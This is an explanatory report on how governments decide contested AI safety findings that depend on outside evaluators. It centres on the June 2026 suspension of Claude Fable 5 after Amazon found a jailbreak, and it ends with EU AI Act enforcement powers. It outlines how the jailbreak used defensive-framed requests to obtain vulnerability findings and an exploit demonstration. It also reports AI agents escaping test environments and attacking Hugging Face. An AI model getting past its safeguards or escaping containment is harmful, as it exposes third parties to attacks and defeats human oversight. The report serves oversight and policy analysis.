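# How regulators decide disputed AI safety questions when they depend on outside evaluators

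## What is in dispute when an AI safety finding is contested, and who decides?

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network. They also add safeguards to stop the model from giving that help, such as training it to refuse or running a second system that blocks certain requests. Governments have begun to review this work and occasionally to act on it, by delaying a release or ordering a company to withdraw a model. The officials who act seldom run their own tests and mostly depend on a third-party evaluator, which is a person or body, other than the developer or the deciding agency, that tests an AI system or investigates an incident and reports the result. When that result conflicts with the developer's account or another evaluator's, the officials face a technical safety dispute, which is a disagreement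 about a factual question that their decision depends on.

In June 2026, the US government used export controls that led the developer Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model three days after release. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model past its safeguards, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about how much it mattered.

### Four kinds of dispute

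- What a model can do. Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a software flaw, but so could every other model that Anthropic tried, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which leaves it open whether Fable 5 gave an attacker anything new.
- Whether a safeguard holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Amazon had found a narrow bypass and not a universal jailbreak, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*.
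- What happened in an incident. In July 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.
- Whether a fix is adequate. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases; someone still had to decide whether that was enough to put the model back on the market.

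These call for different evidence. One good demonstration proves that a model can do something, while a claim that it can't is no stronger than the effort made to get the model to do it. Hardly anyone claims that a safeguard is perfect (Anthropic itself thinks it is probably impossible to make a model impervious to jailbreaks), so people argue about how badly a safeguard failed rather than whether it did. An incident can't be rerun, so the evidence is in logs and people's memories, and the developer holds most of both. A fix has drawbacks as well as benefits. Anthropic's new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, and no test will settle how much of that ordinary users should put up with.

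A contested finding often involves more than one dispute. Anthropic did not deny that Amazon's prompts had worked, but replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. It answered a claim about safeguards with a claim about capability. Both claims bear on how bad a bypass has to be before a government steps in, which isn't a purely factual question. Anthropic writes that governments have no agreed standard for this, and proposes scoring a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and turn into an attack.

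### Who tests and who decides

The developer builds the model, runs the first tests and usually publishes some results in a system card, a document released with the model. The developer also holds nearly everything someone else would need to give a second opinion.

Outside evaluators include non-profits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which investigated the Hugging Face attack, and SecureBio, which tests models' abilities in biology. Some are businesses, such as the contractor Booz Allen, which evaluates AI systems for clients, according to *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026). University researchers study and criticise evaluation methods. An evaluator can also be a rival of the developer. Amazon competes with Anthropic and is also its largest investor and main cloud host, a combination that drew scrutiny in *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*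 (International Business Times UK, 2026). Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) covers proposals for private verifiers who certify models, a single semi-independent testing body, and a government office that approves systems before release.

An outside evaluator's task matters as much as the evaluator's identity. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between checking the developer's own tests, testing the model by other methods, and giving the developer extra help or expertise. An evaluator in the last role isn't really examining the developer's safety claims, so an official who reads that "outside experts tested the model" would want to know which role they had.

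Governments also have testing institutes. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its official remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations, but no power to order anything. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests before release.

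So the office that tests a model often doesn't decide what happens to it, even when the same department is responsible for both. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, formally made the decision on Fable 5, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as peripheral to it. According to the article, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the suspension but had little effect on the outcome, which owed more to a contest among people close to the president. This is one outlet's account of private events, but it is consistent with CAISI's formal position, since nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no direct regulatory powers either, although Transformer credits it with more influence across its government.

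In October 2026 the US administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing office to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and a White House official cited trouble coordinating with Commerce. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes critics who fear that the White House could alter or mute the findings, but also notes the hope that closeness to the president will bring prominence and money. The move would bring the testers closer to the officials who make the decisions, but no one would be bound by the testers' findings.

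A court may end up as the decider too. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and a judge has no testing staff.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation starts from a scenario in which a model could cause harm. For example, a person with little skill could use a model to break into a company's network. Testers can't attack a real company to find out, so they choose tasks that stand in for steps of the attack. A common one is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system.

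The parties may also dispute elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and effort an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods. Testers reword the prompts, train the model further on a set of tasks, give it internet access or software that lets it retry, and sometimes break its safeguards to see what it can do without them. If testers do too little of this, they underestimate the model. They can also overestimate it if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so the institute uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

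Scoring is easy when the model either finds the flag or doesn't. To grade an open-ended answer about laboratory technique, testers need a human expert or a second AI model that follows an expert's checklist. Even a clear pass can mislead. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent may book the right flight but make a huge mistake along the way that nobody will see without looking at every step. Testers also need a baseline, the score that people or other models get on the same tasks.

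Last, someone has to interpret the number, which takes a good deal of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a capture-the-flag score, which might measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. The AI Security Institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and considered the science too young to certify any system as safe. It wrote that before February 2025, a long time ago in this field, but the evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) held similar views. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said it is very hard to make sure that results mean much outside the test settings. He also thought some findings were very meaningful, including evidence that current models don't cheat on their tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

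The British institute sketched three tiers of testing. Quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. Standard tests, which include manual work, take one to two weeks. Deep assessments take several weeks, with teams of experts probing the model and sometimes trials that compare people working with and without its help. SecureBio, asked to assess OpenAI's Astra model before release, agreed to five business days and got four, NPR reports. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Four days is about enough for the quick automated tests without quality checks or a write-up.

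### Why agencies depend on outsiders

Money is one of CAISI's constraints. Transformer puts its 2026 funding at about $15m, counting half of a two-year loan, and UK AISI's at almost six times that. The Associated Press puts CAISI's funding at $10m a year, an eighth of UK AISI's. The estimates are closer than they look, since both imply a UK AISI budget between $80m and $90m. CAISI's technical staff are good by most accounts, but there are few of them, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head.

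A government check also needs computing power and, above all, access to the model. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, engineers to work beside the government's testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing. The offer is useful, but it means that a government check on Anthropic would depend partly on what Anthropic supplies.

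Private evaluators gain access on similar terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes one-off contracts, rarely public, that let developers substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Several of its authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have a stake in demand for better ones, but they are also the people who have seen the contracts. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have the expertise, capacity and agility for the job.

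Legal force doesn't remove the dependence. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and that the state complains the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Even the complaint's count of more than 80 occasions when OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing came from OpenAI.

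### Witness, expert and report

An official may receive evidence from a fact witness, from an expert, or in documents. A fact witness reports what they saw or did. The Amazon researcher who typed the prompts into Fable 5 could say which ones failed, how many tries it took and what came back. An expert interprets evidence and need not have been present. A security specialist, for example, might read the same output and judge whether it would help an attacker. One person can do both, but the two kinds of statement are open to different challenges. A witness may have misremembered or left something out, while an expert may have reasoned badly from an accurate record.

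A written test report usually mixes the two, and it cannot answer a reader's questions. It may also reach readers second-hand. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. By then, according to Transformer, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, so the public heard the government testers' opinion from the company whose product they had tested.

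Outside assessors can have access to a company's documents without having access to its staff. In November 2026 OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors who would work with its internal systems. Their access may include source code, training data and discussions with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Employees "tell you what you're missing," she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people beyond the pre-approved list.

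### Judging the messenger

An official who wants to check a report can rerun the tests, review whether they measure what they are supposed to measure, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum sets out these options for evaluators who check a developer. Rerunning the tests can expose a faulty script, but it requires a near-identical copy of the model and the exact prompts. Reviewing the method requires deep knowledge of the subject and won't catch a faulty script. An agency with a few days and a handful of specialists may be unable to do any of these.

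A regulator that cannot check a finding itself can still defer to its source. Deference means adopting another body's conclusion because of who reached it, without independently checking the reasoning or data. It relies on credibility cues, which are visible signs of trustworthiness such as reputation, credentials, confidence or official status. These cues may or may not indicate accuracy. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defended the action against Fable 5 by describing the source of the finding, Amazon, as "a highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government. That description does not establish what the jailbreak let anyone do.

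The same habit works against evaluators. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended and that it takes no funding from the leading laboratories. Such a connection is a fair reason to check the investigators' work, but it doesn't show whether their findings are correct.

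Relying on a source's record is reasonable, and everyone does it with doctors, but it fails when the record points to the wrong answer and nobody involved can tell. It is hard to say how often this happens in AI regulation because very few such disputes have been decided. The controls on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days and ended after talks between the company and the government. In the California case, no court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Most of the evidence on how officials weigh rival technical claims therefore comes from older fields: courts, drug and nuclear regulation, aviation, and environmental auditing. This evidence applies imperfectly to AI. A drug stays the same compound while people argue about it, whereas Brundage and colleagues note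 that an accurate audit of an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer keeps changing the model and the software around it.

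## How was the dispute over Claude Fable 5 decided in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for firms that use its models to find and repair software flaws. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with the strongest safeguards the company had applied. The safeguards restrict a very capable model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

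In the weeks before the release, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, which would open up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Accounts from people close to Anthropic differ on whether the government approved the release. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person who said that it did. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source who said only that officials knew the date and didn't object.

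Officials distrusted Anthropic before anyone got past Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace this to a feud with the Pentagon over military uses of the company's models, and then to the Glasswing list of organisations with access to an earlier Mythos model. The administration had approved 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, the Amazon report triggered the controls but wasn't the only reason for them.

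### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within two days of the release and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House. Accounts differ on why. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned it on a call about something else, and that officials sent him on to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who says Amazon was answering an administration request for feedback. If the second account is right, officials were not acting on a tip but had asked a competitor of Anthropic, which is also a major investor in it, for its opinion of the new model. Amazon says only that governments often consult it about security risks and that it keeps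 those discussions private.

Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reports. What they said is not public.

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to discuss what to do. They asked for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon, and a person close to the company told Cai and Haslett that he was on the phone within 75 minutes. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without explaining it. An administration official recalled hours of attempts to persuade Anthropic, starting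 early that day, but even by that account the company had less than a day. White House officials also described the controls as a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

Amodei argued in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials that the bypass was narrow, but he did not persuade Bessent or Cairncross. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

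Lutnick had sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that a named item now needs an export licence. Anthropic had to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered "deemed exports", so giving access to a foreigner inside the United States, including one of Anthropic's own employees, counted as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not order it to cut off.

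### What the government said its reason was

Reuters reports that Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he didn't explain which military intelligence uses Fable 5 or Mythos 5 made possible. According to Anthropic, he also gave no details of the security concern. The company learned about the jailbreak allegation from conversations with officials.

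That evening Anthropic complained that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had already read a report that it believed was the basis of the order, and Amodei had spent part of the afternoon arguing about it. But the company didn't have the government's case in writing, so it couldn't know whether the report was the whole case or only part of it.

Officials may well have had another reason. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a separate worry that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group, how it got in or how the White House knew. Financial Express reports that officials suspected the group of using the same jailbreak that Amazon had found. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access with the company, and that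 it blocks use of its products from inside China. This suspicion fits Lutnick's stated reason better than the Amazon report does. If officials relied on it, though, Anthropic spent the afternoon responding to a different concern from the one they acted on.

The government objected partly to Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company showed a "lack of seriousness", and that the controls would never have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. A regulator can reasonably care about this, since a developer that dismisses one report may dismiss others, but Anthropic's conduct doesn't show how dangerous the bypass was.

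### Did the bypass give access to anything dangerous?

Amazon's report isn't public, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from two readers, Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic asked for an opinion. Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* describes how the researchers used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but gave useful answers when the researchers asked in another way. They then turned those answers into test scripts through several manual steps.

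Moussouris and Anthropic describe the results differently. Moussouris mentions scripts for testing repairs. Anthropic mentioned "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" on 12 June, and added on 30 June that in one case the model produced code showing how someone could exploit a flaw. They may mean the same output, because a script that checks for a flaw often has to trigger it. A fair part of the dispute was about whether to call that a test or an exploit, and nobody can settle that question without seeing the script.

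Anthropic's best evidence comes from repeating the tasks in Amazon's report on less capable models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. For the single exploit, it tried eight other models, and all of them, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and doesn't say how many attempts each model needed. But anyone with the report could repeat the tests on publicly sold models, so others could catch a mistaken or invented result. The tests are good evidence that the particular results in Amazon's report gave an attacker nothing new.

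We learn less about the bypass from the replication. If every model can do a task, the task can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Amazon's researchers used flaws that other models could also find, so neither their work nor Anthropic's shows what Fable 5 would have done with the same bypass on a harder target. To find out, someone would have to try the bypass on software whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find, or on a longer attack in which the model has to combine several flaws. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It may have run such a test, but its account doesn't describe one.

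Anthropic also argues that the Amazon technique only bypassed the safety margin in its safeguards. Its classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful, requests that could be either attack or defence, and, as a safety margin, some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic had made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The argument is plausible, given how ordinary the results were, but Anthropic both drew the categories and decided which one the bypass belonged in.

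Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. They also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. An official told Axios that the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. This answer to the replication has some force, because showing that weaker models can solve the easy cases does little to reassure someone who fears the underlying model. Anthropic itself had called Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release. Fable 5 was different because of its safeguards, and outsiders had got past some of them in two days.

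This reasoning would justify withdrawing a powerful model over any bypass. Herrera and Nolan write that officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could get around, while many specialists say that every current model is open to some form of jailbreak and that no technical fix exists. Anthropic said that applying such a standard to everyone would halt all new releases. To justify treating this bypass as an emergency, officials needed some reason to think that it would work on harder and more harmful tasks, but they haven't published one.

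### Who checked Amazon's report?

Moussouris, whom Anthropic chose, is the only outside reviewer known by name, and she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper. She founded Luta Security and created the first programs at Microsoft and the Pentagon that pay people for reporting software flaws. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which sent the letter.

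She concluded that the prompts had worked because they were defensive requests, and that the model had behaved as intended and its guardrails had not been bypassed. She also thought that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for people who repair software. She called the export controls "misguided".

Her review's account of what the researchers did is the closest thing the public has to the report. It helps Anthropic in one respect, because it says the researchers had put their requests to Opus as well as to Fable 5 and Mythos, so the report included a comparison with a less capable model. Most of the review, however, argues about policy. She had spent years helping to win exemptions for defensive work from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, and already had a settled view of how such controls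 affect defenders. She may be right, but a reader who distrusts export controls less than she does could accept all her facts and still think a short suspension was sensible.

Other specialists backed her in an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, which more than 80 had signed by 14 June, according to Reuters. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that other commercial and open models could do what the jailbreak reports described. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper, so their signatures are evidence about the tools they use every day but not about the bypass.

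A White House official told Cai and Haslett that officials had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". The NSA has the expertise to judge such findings, but it had about a day at most, and nobody has said whether its staff tried the technique themselves or just read Amazon's account of it. If the Washington Post is right that the agency was already lobbying for controls, it was also confirming a finding that supported its own position. Anthropic had picked the only other known reviewer.

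The administration did not publicly address Moussouris's findings. In a remark first published by Axios and repeated in Jeremy Kahn's report for Fortune (2026), an unnamed official said that Anthropic had enlisted someone the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Chris Krebs, whom President Trump had dismissed as head of the federal cybersecurity agency, vouched for her analysis, and this apparently made matters worse. The same source suggested that Anthropic's choice of reviewer may have contributed to the controls.

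### Kessler's testimony

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls for the Commerce Department. He had joined some of the calls on 12 June, according to Cai and Haslett. In July he gave the fullest official explanation so far, at a budget hearing before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. Govly's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) dates the hearing to the 15th.

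Representative Pramila Jayapal asked Kessler about Jassy's reported call to the White House, which he would neither confirm nor deny. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When she pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, does that work. He added that the government independently assesses the risks of frontier models.

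His answer establishes which office is responsible for assessment, but not whether CAISI had assessed this bypass, or even seen Amazon's findings, before Lutnick signed the letter. Transformer describes CAISI as peripheral, which suggests that the decision didn't depend on its work. Anthropic doesn't say when CAISI's researchers formed their high opinion of the original safeguards. If they formed it before 12 June, officials sent the letter either despite that favourable assessment or because they thought that even very good safeguards weren't enough for a model like this one. If the researchers formed it afterwards, it couldn't have informed the decision.

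CAISI could clear this up in a paragraph, but it doesn't appear to have issued any statement of its own on Fable 5.

Kessler also confirmed that the decision had not gone through interagency review, and said that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal sign-off. An application to supply one foreign customer would therefore have faced more formal interagency scrutiny than the letter that made both models unavailable to everyone.

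A month earlier, on 18 June, four House members from both parties had sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports the decision relied on, who had prepared them, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. They requested a reply by 26 June, but the department doesn't appear to have published one.

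### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day from 12 June, first remotely and then in Washington. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that weekend that the issue should be easy to resolve and that the next move was Anthropic's. But by Tuesday 16 June, Herrera and Nolan found the two sides at an impasse. Two days later, Politico reported that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal that would restore access and set up a joint way of judging future jailbreaks.

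On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions he had imposed two weeks earlier. Anthropic could again offer Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" (the risk that a model reaches the wrong users) and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He kept the right to change the list at any time.

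Fable 5 stayed under the controls, so the government first released the version with fewer safeguards and held back the one with more. That order makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model, because they could vet a list of organisations but not the public. It would be odd if their main concern were the quality of the safeguards.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He cited his bureau's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. The withdrawal letter dropped the licence requirement for both models, but Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access. The government therefore seems to have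 kept some control over Mythos 5 after the legal order ended.

The word "now" implies that something had changed since 12 June, and two changes are public. Anthropic had trained the new classifier, and it had made promises to the government. Besides early access and help with testing, it promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, let them test the safeguards it builds in response, and show them its threat reports before publication. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. It is not public whether the government made any of this a condition.

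The classifier is a smaller change than the 99% figure suggests. That figure covers only "the specific technique" in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for variations on it, which an attacker would try next. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same exploit in Anthropic's tests. Someone who only wanted the results in Amazon's report could presumably still get them. The classifier is more useful if the bypass would also have worked on harder tasks, a possibility Anthropic had played down.

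Moussouris had predicted that any fix would fail or do harm. If the 99% figure is right, she was wrong that it would fail, at least for this one technique. She was right that it would hinder harmless coding work, and after the controls ended she complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that get in the way of defenders.

These events don't show who was right on 12 June. The government may have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a real danger, because officials came to accept that there had been little danger, or because they had got the cooperation they wanted. Anthropic's promises and the classifier arrived together, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered. Officials had reportedly demanded at the start a guardrail that nobody could bypass, but the settlement did not include one.

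### Did the same thing happen to OpenAI?

The case may already work as a rule for other developers. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". The president's June executive order asks developers to share powerful models with the government voluntarily before release. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of a model if they don't share it.

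By the end of June, the government had also put an OpenAI model through reviews that the company called unsustainable, according to Axios. Axios doesn't name the model, but the timing fits GPT-5.6. Axios mentions no export-control letter to OpenAI, no outside jailbreak report and no order to withdraw a model already in use. This limited evidence suggests that OpenAI faced the same demand for government review but not the same kind of order. The four House members had asked whether the department had sent other developers letters like the one Anthropic received, and that question also seems to have received no public answer.

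### Who had seen what, and when

The table covers only what public accounts support. Officials may have seen more than they have disclosed.

| By | Officials who decided | NSA and CAISI | Anthropic | Outside experts and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Notice of the release, according to a source close to Anthropic | Unclear: Anthropic credits pre-release tests to "the US government" without naming an agency | Results of its own and outside testing | Anthropic's launch post |
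| 11 June | Jassy's spoken account and, according to Axios, Amazon's report | Nothing known about Amazon's findings | Amazon's finding | Nothing about the finding |
| 12 June | An NSA opinion and Amodei's objections by phone | NSA: Amazon's findings. CAISI: apparently the model, but it is unclear whether it saw the findings | A report it believed to be the basis of the order, officials' spoken claims and Lutnick's letter | Anthropic's statement |
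| 16 June | Explanations from Anthropic's technical staff | Nothing further known | Officials' position, from near-daily meetings | Moussouris: Amazon's report. The public: her summary and the text of Lutnick's letter |
| 26 June | Commerce's first evaluation of diversion risks | Nothing further known | The letter of partial approval | Press accounts of that letter |
| 30 June | Commerce's second evaluation of diversion risks | CAISI: the old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic | Its replication on weaker models and tests of the new classifier | Anthropic's summary of both, and Lutnick's announcement |
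| Still unpublished | Both Commerce evaluations, the criteria for lifting the controls and any evidence of Chinese access | The NSA's opinion and CAISI's test results | The full data from the replication and the classifier tests | Amazon's report |

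## What powers, deadlines and standards of proof bind the agencies?

When the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, the law did not require officials to explain their grounds in detail, hear Anthropic's reply or defend their reasoning in court. European regulators would have to do all three, although in an emergency they could act first and hear the company afterwards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for large AI models since 2 August 2026. The United States has no comparable statute and relies on voluntary testing and export controls.

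### How a European case begins

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It puts extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The European Commission's AI Office handles these cases. The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the office on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

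The panel can start a case by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". *Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires only "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, but the panel doesn't have to test the model or hear from the developer first. A simple majority of members must approve the alert (31 votes if all 60 seats are filled), according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an unofficial copy of the panel's rules. The panel can later correct or withdraw an alert.

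This is a low threshold, but an alert doesn't restrict anyone. After receiving one, the Commission may use its powers once it has informed a board of national representatives, or it may do nothing. The panel is still new and held only its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The Commission can also begin without an alert. Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain to the Commission that the model's developer has broken the Act, as *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains. A company in Amazon's position might qualify if it had built a product on Fable 5, but it would have to allege a breach of the Act, and a worrying test result isn't necessarily a breach.

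### What the Commission can ask a developer

The European Commission says its first choice is informal "compliance dialogues" with developers. If these aren't enough, it can demand documents and other information under Article 91. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, list what it wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. The article sets no minimum time to reply, so the Commission sets each deadline case by case.

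The European Commission's AI Office first used its power to request information three weeks after that power took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who is well placed to know because his firm represents model developers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data. The other went to an undisclosed number of developers and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

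According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The title could wrongly suggest that replying was optional, because companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about certain AI products, although they can be fined for a misleading answer, according to Mondaq. For requests about the underlying models, however, developers "shall supply" the information under Article 91, and the Act's article on penalties lists failure to do so as a ground for a fine. The companies replied, and by early November the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

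On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other journalists that both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents have been doing. If so, threatening them with a fine won't produce the missing facts, and someone will have to examine the logs.

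The Commission appears only to have asked questions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* had reported an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn, but in November Virkkunen still said that investigations could follow.

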